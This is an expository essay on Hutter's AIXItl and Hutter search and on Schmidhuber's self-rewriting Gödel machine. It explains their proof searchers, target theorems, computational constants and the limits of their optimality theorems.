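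Each of these programs outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. To prevent programs from being chosen for inflated estimates, AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never overstate their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Before its first action, it goes through all strings of length L, keeps the valid proofs of this kind, and discards programs longer than l bits. In every cycle it then runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has not finished after t steps, its estimate for that cycle is set to zero.

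The set-up takes on the order of L²·2^L steps and each decision on the order of 2^l·t. Hutter's earlier paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* gives the same formula for the set-up. Schmidhuber gives L·2^L, but the difference is small compared with the exponential. If L = 1,000, l = 100 and t = 10^6, the set-up takes about 10^307 steps and each decision about 10^36, as many as Levin's search needs to find a 100-bit solver that takes a million steps. The agent would have to make some 10^271 decisions before they had taken as many steps in total as the set-up.

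With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a decision takes only about a second, but a 20-bit program is less than three characters long. Hutter therefore thinks that a direct implementation is feasible at best in toy environments. He adds that the set-up typically takes much more computation than any reasonable number of decisions, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program itself.

AIXItl also has to finish its set-up, which includes examining proofs, before it can act. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXItl would earn nothing there until it had finished examining proofs, and O() notation ignores that loss because the set-up time is a constant. A constant can hide any finite amount of work. In Hutter's example, AIXItl could use a long enough set-up to find the prime factors behind a public encryption key, which would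 make decrypting messages easy, but no practical set-up time would be long enough.

The guarantee AIXItl gets in return is weaker than it may seem. Hutter's theorem ranks programs by their own estimates of future reward, so a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate loses to one that acts less well but can. Switching between programs may also do harm. For example, one chess program may steer towards positions that only it can play well, and another may then take over mid-game.

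### Attempts to shrink the constants

Hutter hoped that replacing blind enumeration with a more elaborate theorem prover would bring his algorithm closer to practical use, possibly for restricted classes of problems. A prover that builds proofs one valid inference at a time avoids most strings, but the number of valid proofs still grows exponentially with their length. A prover that guessed well which proofs to try would save more. If such a prover, perhaps a language model trained to write formal proofs, found the 1,000-bit proof after 10^12 attempts instead of 10^301, the search would take 10^18 steps at a million steps per check. That is about 17 minutes on a million processors that each do a billion steps per second.

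This would make an enormous difference, and the theorem would still hold if A gave half its time to the prover and half to the enumeration, which at most doubles c_p. But the theorem could then guarantee only the doubled c_p, since nobody knows in advance which problems the prover will succeed on. The prover also does not reduce d_p. To reduce d_p, B would have to divide its time among the few programs found so far instead of reserving a share for every possible program.

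Schmidhuber's approach is to search for "proof techniques", his term for programs that write proofs. A proof of a million bits may be so regular that a program of 200 bits can print it. The factor is then 2^200, or about 10^60, instead of 2^1,000,000. That is still far too large, and the approach does not help with proofs that have no short description. Schmidhuber also objects that Hutter's algorithm looks for programs that are provably correct on every input, even when the user wants the answer for only one.

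Hutter's most ambitious suggestion, which he calls speculative, is to use holographic proofs. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991) how to rewrite a proof so that a checker can test it by reading a few randomly chosen places. The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Hutter writes that such proofs would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms, which would turn 10^309 into roughly a thousand.

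Faster checking alone does not imply this. In the example above, checking contributes a factor of 10^6 to c_p, and the number of candidates contributes a factor of 10^301. Even if checking took a single step, c_p would be about 10^303. The random test also has a small chance of accepting a false proof, and with so many candidates it would have to be repeated many times to make that chance negligible. The constant d_p does not involve checking proofs at all. Reducing c_p to near its logarithm would require finding proofs almost as easily as checking them. Whether this is possible in general is the open P versus NP problem, and most computer scientists expect that it is not. Hutter's suggestion appears to have had no published follow-up.

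### Why Levin's search has been useful anyway

Hutter also notes that Levin's search, despite its own enormous constant, has solved difficult machine-learning problems "when handled with care", and he expects the same of his algorithm.

Applying Levin search carefully largely meant giving up universality. Schmidhuber describes the versions that he and his colleagues used in the 1990s as "rather general but nonuniversal", and the problems as toy problems that traditional methods could not solve. The exponent in Levin's factor is the length of the solution in the search's programming language. If that language has an instruction for each thing the task requires, the solution may be only a few instructions long.

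Levin tree search, which Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes this use of prior knowledge explicit. It searches a tree of possible moves for a path to a goal, using a policy that gives each move a probability. Each node's score is the number of moves taken to reach it divided by the product of their probabilities, and the search always explores the node with the lowest score next. The number of nodes it explores is at most the solution's score. Levin's original bound has the same form, with 2^(−l(p)) as the probability of program p.

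*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) discusses a level with a 25-move solution in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. If a policy gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4, the bound would be 25·4^25, or about 3·10^16 nodes. If the policy gave the right move a probability of 0.9 every time, the bound would be about 350 nodes.

Two 2026 papers extend this method. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* uses steps in a language model's reasoning as the moves, and *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* develops a variant that starts new searches from promising nodes. The speed of all these methods depends on how good the policy is. They support Hutter's expectation only to the extent that someone can also find good guidance for proof search, for example by adding useful theorems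 to the axioms so that the remaining proofs are short.

### Optimal at sizes nobody meets

Hutter's theorem is a remarkable existence result, since one can write down M today without knowing the methods it will eventually match. But unless the proof is very short, someone who wants to multiply matrices would do better to use the schoolbook method than to run M.

Hutter calls the bounds for his constants "tremendous" and suggests reading his paper as another warning about O() notation. In a later guide, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, he writes that his algorithm removes the multiplicative constant from Levin's search but has an even larger additive constant. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, a blog post on both algorithms, describes a factor of 2^(2^1000) as "only very technically a constant".

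Other algorithms, such as those for fast matrix multiplication, have the same defect in a milder form. Some software uses the n^2.81 method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, for large matrices, although Hutter writes that nobody uses it in practice because its constant factor makes the cubic method faster at every size that occurs. His criticism is true of later methods with much smaller exponents. A better construction may reduce the constants in these methods, whereas the constant in Hutter's algorithm comes from the exhaustive search itself.

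Hutter ends his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes. He writes that Levin's search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm suggest it does, though perhaps only because nobody has yet done better. One possible way to do better is to let the proof searcher improve itself. Hutter's proof searcher is fixed, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own once it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

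## How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The problem solver does the machine's job, such as steering a robot. The proof searcher looks for a proof that some change to the code would increase the machine's utility, and once it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine can change the proof searcher's code too. Bas Steunebrink, an IDSIA researcher who was trying to build such a machine, counts a scheduler as a third part (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, and the searcher can rewrite it as well.

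Version 5 of Schmidhuber's paper, from December 2006, works out one machine of this kind in detail.

### The state and the goal

The machine has a single life of T steps, and T may be unknown. Everything in its storage at step t forms one long bit string, the state s(t). In each step the hardware performs one elementary operation, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current one and the state of the environment, Env(t). Some parts of the string have names:

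| Part of the state | What it holds | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| time | the number of the current step | the hardware, at every step |
| x | the latest input from the environment, including rewards | the environment, when a program requests input |
| y | the output, such as a control signal for a robot | the problem solver |
| p | the software, which consists of the problem solver e and the proof searcher | switchprog |
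| proof | the theorems that the current proof attempt has produced so far | the proof instructions |
| switchprog | a candidate program for rewriting p | the instruction set-switchprog |
| switchbit | 0 at first, and 1 once the machine has committed itself to a rewrite | the instruction check |

The hardware can be a Turing machine or an ordinary computer. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) adds recurrent neural networks, whose initial software would be a pattern of network activity. The solver e can be any learning algorithm, however poor, or even Hutter's AIXItl.

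The machine's goal is a utility function. The standard choice is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the expected value if μ describes how the environment behaves. μ may be unknown, except that it belongs to some set M of possible distributions. The machine's lifetime T may depend on its actions, so actions that extend T can increase its utility.

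Time spent on proofs is also part of the machine's lifetime, so this utility function counts every step that O() notation would ignore. The machine can use other utility functions, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, as long as a formula can express them.

Ordinary computing problems fit this scheme. For the travelling salesman problem, the only reward comes at time T and equals 1 divided by the length of the shortest round trip found by then. For Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the reward can be 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to prove or disprove it, so a faster answer earns more. Schmidhuber also imagines a robot that needs a litre of petrol per hour, has to find hidden depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts.

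### What the axioms describe

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings. Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups.

Hardware axioms describe how the state changes from one step to the next. In Schmidhuber's example, bits 1 to 64 hold the instruction pointer, which is the address of the next instruction. The axiom is that if these bits encode n at step t, and bit 65 is 0, meaning no jump is due, then they encode n + 1 at step t + 1. The axiom excludes the largest numbers, which would overflow. With enough axioms like this, a proof can trace what any program on the machine will do. Real hardware makes errors, so Schmidhuber thinks it may be most realistic to give only probabilities for the next state. Theorems about the machine would then hold only with some probability.

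Reward axioms set the penalty for each instruction and output, and the value of certain inputs. For example, the total reward may rise by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 are both 1. Schmidhuber assumes that only outside inputs can change these two bits. Without that assumption, a program could collect the reward by setting the bits itself.

Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs. A weak axiom requires only that the distribution μ be computable. A stronger one adopts Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, under which environments that take long to compute are unlikely. The strongest axioms completely specify what the environment will do. Stronger assumptions make more theorems provable, but if they are false, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite.

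The fourth group covers uncertainty and consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability theory and string manipulation. Together with the other groups, these axioms yield theorems about future inputs, for example that a certain bit pattern will arrive within the next 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%. Utility axioms define the function u.

The initial-state axioms give the contents of storage at step 1, such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010". Together with the hardware axioms, they determine everything the machine will do, apart from the effects of its inputs.

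### How a program can describe itself

The initial-state axioms must describe the software p, which includes the axioms themselves. The software cannot store a complete list of its own bits, because the list would have to include the bits of the list, and p needs room for other things as well. Schmidhuber notes very briefly that software can instead include a program that prints the software.

A Gödel machine can describe all of its initial software while storing a copy of only half of it. Suppose the solver, the proof searcher and a routine for generating axioms together form a piece of code C that is 10,000 bits long. The initial software p is C followed by d, an exact copy of C. Since C and d are identical, the routine can reconstruct all of p by reading d twice. If a proof needs bit 12,345 of p, the routine looks up bit 2,345 of d.

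The string d does not contain a copy of itself, so there is no regress. The routine can still supply every bit of p, including the bits of d and of the routine itself. This method doubles the length of p. The contrary program in the proof of Gödel's theorem can obtain its own text in the same way.

These axioms concern step 1 only, so they remain true after the machine has rewritten itself.

### The six instructions

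The proof searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs short programs called proof techniques, which write them. Schmidhuber suggests a variant of the programming languages Prolog or Forth for this purpose. A proof technique can read any part of the state, including the code of the proof searcher that is running it. It can write freely only in a reserved area of scratch storage, which the searcher clears before it tests the next technique. Apart from ordinary arithmetic, a technique has six special instructions:

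- get-axiom(n) appends the n-th axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the k-th inference rule to theorems m and n and appends the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
- delete-theorem(m) removes theorem m to free storage. Later steps can no longer use it.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch storage into switchprog.
- check() finds out whether the last theorem justifies running switchprog, and runs it if so.
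- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the current state and appends their value as a theorem.

Suppose theorem 1 states that the instruction pointer holds 5 at step 200 and no jump is due, and theorem 2 is the hardware axiom that the pointer then increases by 1 at the next step. The rule that B follows from A and "A implies B" gives theorem 3, that the pointer holds 6 at step 201. A proof technique can change the proof only through the machine's built-in proof instructions, so it cannot insert a line that does not follow. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, the machine therefore does not need to check proofs line by line.

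The unusual instruction is state2theorem, which lets the machine look at its own storage and record what it finds as a theorem. Deriving the current state from the initial one could take a very long proof after a billion steps, and it may be impossible because the state depends on inputs that the axioms do not predict. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at step 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction needed the 5,555 steps in between to check that it could read these bits safely and to read the clock.

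Reading can fail because some parts of the state change while the instruction reads them. For example, the reading routine itself changes the instruction pointer many times. The routine therefore first checks whether the requested bits will stay constant during the read, and does nothing if they won't. The hardware could also save a copy of its fast-changing parts at regular intervals. Sometimes an unreadable value can be deduced from the code. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning usually assumes that the data stay the same during the reasoning, and that this assumption fails when a program reasons about itself as it runs. By default, his system interrupts a process before inspecting it.

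### The target theorem

Before the machine may run switchprog, it must prove a target theorem, which has the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means that the value of switchbit in the state at time t₁ is replaced with the one in the brackets. If switchbit is 1, control passes to switchprog. If it is 0, the machine continues to run p, which keeps searching for other rewrites. The theorem therefore states that switching at time t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing the search. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem depends on this comparison between switching now and everything the search might still find.

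The formula does not mention switchprog because the state s(t₁) contains it, so a proof must also establish what switchprog will hold at t₁. If a proof technique were about to replace that program with another, the theorem would have to be true of the replacement.

The theorem must refer to a future time t₁ because it compares two exact states, and the machine's state keeps changing while the machine examines the proof. Schmidhuber (2003) notes in *The New AI* that verifying the proof and handing over control also use up part of the machine's lifetime. A proof technique therefore has to pick a time slightly ahead and prove the theorem for that time.

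The instruction check() first tests whether the last theorem has the right form, and then whether enough time remains before t₁. Suppose a technique calls check() at step 1,000,000 with t₁ = 1,000,500. If the test takes 300 steps, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and starts switchprog. If t₁ had been 1,000,100, check() would not have started switchprog, and the technique would have needed a new proof with a later t₁. No other instruction can set switchbit or start switchprog.

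Once switchprog is running, it may rewrite the whole state except for the clock and the inputs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which models a self-improving program on Schmidhuber's machine, restates this rule.

### The initial proof searcher

The machine can start with any proof searcher. Schmidhuber proposes bias-optimal proof search (BIOPS), which applies Levin's search to proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs. BIOPS can therefore find a long but repetitive proof early if a short technique generates it.

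BIOPS starts with a probability P(w) for each proof technique w. Schmidhuber calls these probabilities the bias. If the language has K instructions, a simple choice is P(w) = K^(−l(w)), where l(w) is the number of instructions in w. With K = 64, a technique of five instructions has probability 64^(−5) = 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. A designer who expects some instructions to be more useful can give them higher probabilities.

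The search proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, BIOPS runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i·P(w) steps, and undoes its changes to the scratch storage. The techniques form a prefix-free code, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and phase i takes at most 2^i steps, not counting the time spent undoing changes. The five-instruction technique gets its first step in phase 30 and two steps in phase 31. If it needs 100 steps, it succeeds in phase 37, which allows it 128. By then BIOPS has taken at most 2^38 steps, or about 2.7·10^11.

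A bias-optimal searcher never spends more of its time on a candidate than the candidate's probability warrants. More precisely, a searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for any total search time T_total, it solves every problem that has a solution q with

t(q) ≤ P(q)·T_total / n,

where t(q) is the time needed to create and test q. If a solution has probability 1/1000 and takes 50 steps, a searcher with n = 1 finds it within 50,000 steps, and one with n = 8 within 400,000. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this definition leaves no constant unspecified. But it judges the searcher only relative to the bias, and a searcher can be perfectly bias-optimal and still hopeless if P gives the right technique a tiny probability.

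Schmidhuber also proves an asymptotic bound. Suppose some technique w always finds a proof of difficulty k within f(k) steps, no matter when it starts. BIOPS then needs at most O(f(k)) steps, because w succeeds no later than the first phase i in which 2^i·P(w) is at least f(k). In that phase, 2^i is less than 2·f(k)/P(w). All phases up to and including this one take less than 2·2^i steps, so the total is below 4·f(k)/P(w). Undoing each technique's changes may roughly double this.

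The factor 1/P(w) does not depend on k, so O() notation hides it, as it hides the factor 2^l(p) in Levin's search. The bound is informative for a sequence of ever harder proofs that one technique can produce. But a Gödel machine looking for its first rewrite needs only one proof, and whether it finds that proof at all depends on the hidden factor.

The condition that w succeeds no matter when it starts has no counterpart in Levin's search, where a program given the same input always does the same thing. A proof technique can read inputs and other parts of the state that change over time, so it may fail at one time and succeed later, after new information has arrived.

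### A rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine

Suppose the machine's lifetime is 10^12 steps. Halfway through, a proof technique has written a program into switchprog that replaces one subroutine of the proof searcher with a version twice as fast. The replacement takes 10^6 steps, and the old subroutine takes up a tenth of all the steps the machine executes.

The old subroutine would use 5·10^10 of the remaining 5·10^11 steps. The new one does the same work in half as many, which saves 2.5·10^10 steps, or 25,000 times the number spent on the rewrite. The savings make up for the rewrite once the machine has done work that would have taken it 2·10^7 steps with the old subroutine.

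This calculation does not yet prove the target theorem, which is about reward, not speed. The proof must show that the new subroutine gives the same results as the old one in half the time. It must also show that the program in switchprog finishes within 10^6 steps, leaves the rest of the software unchanged, resets switchbit, and returns control to the search at the point where it stopped. The proof can derive these facts about the code from the hardware axioms and the contents of storage.

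The proof must also show from the axioms that the interruption does no serious harm. On a computer that does a billion steps per second, the interruption lasts a millisecond, which would matter to few robots. And the proof must show that faster proof search raises the expected reward. If the problem solver already earns the highest possible reward, saving time cannot increase it, so the target theorem is false. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which would permit a rewrite that leaves the expected reward unchanged.

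The machine can do all this without computing its expected utility or predicting which rewrites its search would find. The rewritten machine continues the same search, so it can find every later rewrite that the old machine would have found, but sooner. If the axioms imply that finding them sooner gains more reward than the interruption loses, switching is better whatever the expected reward is. Schmidhuber illustrates this with a speed-up by a factor of 2 and writes that such a proof "may be easy". He does not give one, and the step from speed to reward depends entirely on the axioms about rewards and the environment.

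Whether a rewrite is worthwhile depends on how much time is left. With only 10^7 steps left, the same rewrite would use a million steps to save at most 500,000. A target theorem therefore has to refer to a particular time t₁.

The required proof is hard to find. Suppose a proof technique needs 10,000 steps to write it. By the bound above, BIOPS is sure to find this technique within 10^12 steps only if 1/P(w) is at most 2.5·10^7. With 64 equally likely instructions, that limits the technique to four instructions, even if the searcher gets all the machine's time and the clean-up is free. Four instructions are hardly enough to write a new subroutine and prove that it works. If the machine ran for a century at a billion steps per second, the limit would rise only to seven.

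The designer therefore has to supply most of the knowledge, either as powerful instructions for the proof techniques or as additional axioms. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems should be added to the axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he acknowledged that no practical implementation existed yet, and that building one would probably require choosing the initial axioms and proof searcher carefully.

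Some target theorems have short proofs. If the initial solver is AIXItl and the best policy is to keep pressing a lever, simple axioms can yield a short proof that the machine should abandon AIXItl's set-up and start pressing. Schmidhuber also points out that situations can be constructed in which no target theorem is provable. The machine then keeps running its initial solver, which gets less time than it would without the proof search.

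### What the machine may change

One of the simplest rewrites changes only how the machine divides its time between solver and searcher. A rewrite may also improve the solver without changing the searcher. For example, the machine may prove that it should run certain experiments to learn more about its environment, because the expected gain from the information exceeds the loss from running them. Such a rewrite can be right even if the experiments reveal nothing useful.

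Schmidhuber expects the machine to often change parts of its proof searcher without giving up the search. It might speed up a subroutine or change the probabilities P(w) so that the techniques most useful for its task come earlier. If it keeps BIOPS, it can also reuse successful proof techniques through a method from his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver. The machine may also replace or extend its axioms, for instance by adding theorems it has already derived from them, which shortens later proofs.

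Small rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the machine's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The machine does not have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home hungry. So it rewrites just enough of its policy to set off and leaves the details of the route for later.

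Some rewrites are drastic. If the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher, since further search would only slow it down. A machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might spend ten of them building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to its computing speed and it receives none during construction, the new hardware has to be only about 11% faster to increase its total reward. The machine may also change its utility function or the target theorem, but only if it can prove that the change is an improvement by its current utility function.

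## What the Gödel machine's optimality theorem establishes

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is his answer to the worry that the Gödel machine is greedy. The machine carries out the first improvement it can prove, and a small gain now might rule out a larger one later.

The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the rewrite program, switchprog, has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative switchprog later.

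The proof takes only a few lines. At time t₁ the machine can either start switchprog or keep running its present software. The second option includes every rewrite that the searcher would later find and carry out. The target theorem is that the first option has the higher utility. If it were worth waiting for a better rewrite, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that a machine with consistent axioms could not prove it.

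Suppose the present solver earns a reward of 1 per step. Switchprog holds a program A that would earn 2 per step but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher keeps running, it will find and install a program B after another million steps, and B earns 3 per step. With ten million steps left, switching to A earns 20 million, while waiting earns 28 million (1 million before B arrives and 27 million afterwards). The target theorem for A is therefore false. With only 1.5 million steps left, A earns 3 million and waiting earns 2.5 million, so A is the right choice. The two are equal with two million steps left. A version of A that kept the searcher running at the same pace would be worth installing even with ten million steps left, since it would earn 29 million (2 million before B arrives and 27 million afterwards).

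With the relaxed target theorem (≥ in place of >), the same argument shows that switching is at least as good as waiting.

In both versions, the conclusion repeats the target theorem almost word for word. The Global Optimality Theorem adds only that a target theorem is true if the machine has proved it.

### Optimal relative to what

Schmidhuber calls the chosen switchprog the best of all possible relevant self-changes, relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. In the example, B is a better program than A, but the machine doesn't have B yet, and with 1.5 million steps left, waiting for B would lose more reward than switching to it would add. Even a program that earned 1,000 per step would not affect the choice if the searcher was never going to find it.

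A poor searcher makes it easier for a rewrite to be "globally optimal". If the searcher will find nothing else, continuing to search yields only the present solver's utility, so the target theorem is true of any program that yields slightly more. Schmidhuber notes that the optimality theorem holds for whichever initial searcher the designer chooses.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Suppose the axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem, and the initial solver produces random outputs. The machine then produces random outputs for its whole life without violating the theorem, which applies only to rewrites the machine makes. The theorem sets no deadline either, so a machine that finds its first rewrite after 99% of its life still satisfies it. A rewrite that raises the reward from 1 to 1.01 per step can be optimal in this sense even if some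 other program would earn 1,000 per step.

The comparison with waiting also makes proofs harder to find. To justify a program that deletes the searcher, the machine has to prove an upper limit on what further search could gain. The proof is easy if pressing a lever already earns the highest possible reward. In most tasks nobody knows such a limit, so rewrites that preserve the search are more promising.

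### Consistency is not enough

In his proof, Schmidhuber infers from the target theorem being false that the machine cannot prove it. Consistency does not justify this inference, because a consistent system can prove a false statement as long as it does not also prove the statement's true negation.

The standard example starts from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. If these axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore creates no contradiction, because deriving one would amount to proving consistency within Peano arithmetic. The enlarged system is consistent but has a false axiom. For instance, it proves that a program searching Peano arithmetic for a proof of 0 = 1 will eventually halt, although the program runs forever.

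Suppose a Gödel machine with these axioms has an unlimited lifetime, and its environment offers either a prize of 1 immediately or a prize of 2 when the search for a proof of 0 = 1 halts. The initial solver would take the 1. A proof technique writes a switchprog that chooses the 2 instead. The axioms imply that the 2 will arrive, so the machine can prove the target theorem. It then makes the switch, but it gets nothing because the search never halts.

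The argument requires soundness, meaning that everything the system proves is true, or at least that every target theorem it proves is true. A weaker property, 1-consistency, would be enough to exclude this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a system as 1-consistent if, roughly, it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with this property", where a finite check can settle whether a given number has the property. "The program halts after some number of steps" has this form.

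Consistency is enough to rule out false target theorems in one special case, where the machine has a known, finite lifetime and the axioms correctly determine every step that it and its environment will take. A finite calculation then settles which option earns more, and the axioms can prove its result. If they also proved a false target theorem, they would be inconsistent.

In *Consistency and Optimality*, Chen, Flum and Müller use the same reasoning for a relative of Hutter search. Their algorithm lists the programs that a theory T proves correct for a given yes-or-no problem. It runs each one alongside a slow program known to be correct and returns whichever answer comes first. If a listed program gave a wrong answer, T could prove the results of both computations, which would contradict its proof that the program is correct. So if T is consistent, the algorithm is correct. The converse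 also holds for problems that no algorithm solves in polynomial time, because an inconsistent T proves that a program answering yes to everything is correct. The algorithm then finishes in polynomial time, so it must sometimes be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also make van Emde Boas's remark to Hutter more precise. A theory that extends T can prove their algorithm correct if and only if it can prove that T is consistent.

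A Gödel machine in the real world also needs its axioms about the world to be true. If an axiom states that the shops close at nine when they close at half past eight, no contradiction in arithmetic follows, but the machine may prove that it has time for one more experiment before shopping and then arrive too late to buy anything.

Observations can also contradict a false axiom. The instruction state2theorem turns what the machine reads into theorems. Suppose an axiom states that pressing a lever always brings a reward, and the machine records a press that brought none. It then has contradictory theorems, from which it can prove anything, including every target theorem. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems, since an unlikely event does not contradict an axiom that gives it a low probability. But the probabilities can still be wrong.

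Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that overly powerful reasoning can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad rewrites, while overly weak reasoning misses obviously good ones.

### Compared with Hutter search and AIXItl

Schmidhuber regards Hutter's two algorithms as the closest relatives of the Gödel machine. The main differences are these:

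| | Hutter search | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof searcher | fixed | fixed, and finishes before the first action | open to rewriting |
| What a proof must show | a program is correct on every input and keeps to its time bound | a program never overstates its expected reward | switching now has higher utility than continuing |
| Goal | quick answers to a well-defined problem | expected reward | any utility function that a formula can express |
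| Time spent on proofs | a constant that O() notation omits | a constant that O() notation omits | a cost that the utility function can include |
| Guarantee | close to the best provable competitor on large inputs | at least as good as any rival within its size and time limits, judged by provable estimates | each rewrite is better than continuing the search |

Hutter's theorems concern the algorithm's eventual performance, whereas Schmidhuber's concerns single decisions. A designer can get some of both kinds of guarantee by using Hutter search or AIXItl as the machine's initial solver. If the solver gets half of the machine's time, it runs at half speed until the first rewrite. Unlike the Gödel machine, AIXItl needs a distribution over environments that a program can enumerate.

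Schmidhuber's theorem would hold even if the proof searcher could not be rewritten. He writes that it depends crucially on the absence of unmodifiable software, but the short proof does not use this condition. If a machine had a fixed proof searcher and could rewrite only the solver, continuing the search would still include everything the searcher might find later, so a proved rewrite would still be better than waiting. The machine could install a solver with its own faster prover, but it could never stop running the old searcher. If that searcher took half of the machine's time, the loss would be permanent. Being able to rewrite the searcher therefore increases what a rewrite can gain.

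His objection that Hutter search proves more than necessary is also fairly weak. Suppose the task is to decide whether a particular even number greater than 2 is prime. A program that always answers "not prime" would be right about this number but wrong about 7, so Hutter search cannot use it. But it can use a program that answers "not prime" for even numbers above 2 and runs the slow original program on all others. Adding such a fallback turns many tricks for a single input into programs that are correct on every input, though it makes the program and its proof somewhat longer. The Gödel machine doesn't need this extra length, but its own proofs must account for the clock, the contents of storage and the value of further search.

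### The cost of the first proof

Levin's and Hutter's searchers are fixed, so their huge constants never shrink. Schmidhuber claims that a Gödel machine can reduce such constants by rewriting its searcher.

Changing the instruction probabilities used by BIOPS, the initial proof searcher, can make it much faster. With 64 equally likely instructions, a proof technique of ten instructions has probability 2^(−60). The phase in which BIOPS first runs it for a single step can take 2^60 steps, or about 37 years at a billion steps per second. Suppose the machine changes the probabilities so that four useful instructions get 1/8 each and the other sixty share the remaining half. A ten-instruction technique that uses only those four then has probability 2^(−30), and the phase that first runs it takes about a second. O() notation does not distinguish the two searchers, because it ignores constant factors.

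But the machine needs a proof before it can change the probabilities, and BIOPS has to find that proof using the old probabilities. If the technique for this proof also has ten instructions, the search takes 37 years before the machine can make the change. Self-rewriting does not shorten this search, because the machine runs BIOPS unchanged until the first rewrite. If the technique needed only four instructions and a million steps, BIOPS would find the proof in a phase of about 2^44 steps, which takes roughly five hours.

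The claim is therefore plausible only for machines that have an easy first rewrite. In this example, the proof must also show that the four favoured instructions will be useful in future searches. This has to follow from the axioms about the machine's tasks, since arithmetic alone does not imply it.

### Rice's theorem and unprovable improvements

Several objections concern what the machine can prove. One is based on Rice's theorem, which calls a property of computable functions trivial if all of them have it or none do. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. Schmidhuber grants that only improvements that are trivial in this sense may be provably useful, but he replies that scientists regard many such trivial results as important. He adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many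 inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events.

A simpler reply is that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, while the machine needs proofs about only a few. Programmers can prove that a particular sorting program sorts, although no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The reply about limited lifetimes is less helpful in practice, because a question with finitely many cases is decidable in principle, but checking them all may take longer than the machine's lifetime.

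The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Schmidhuber argues that humans cannot do much about such improvements either, but this is true only up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a statement is unprovable only relative to a particular system, and that another system can prove it, if only by taking it as an axiom. Mathematicians can argue for new axioms, but a Gödel machine may adopt them only if it can prove from its old ones that this is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's argument is stronger if the machine has the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. Some arithmetical truths cannot be proved from those axioms, so people using ordinary methods could not prove them either.

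People also make improvements without proving them. Banks rely on encryption that nobody has proved secure, because decades of attempts to break it have failed. A Gödel machine can take account of evidence because its utility is an expected value, but the probabilities it uses are about the environment. Whether a fast method for breaking a code exists is a mathematical question, and the machine's axioms include no way to treat an unproved mathematical statement as 99% likely.

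### Uncertain environments and no free lunch

Other critics doubt that formal proofs make sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber points to the machine's axioms for probability theory and to the many proofs about random environments in the machine-learning literature. He also argues that a finite text can describe an environment that no program can compute, as physics textbooks do with the real numbers, and that a proof can use the description.

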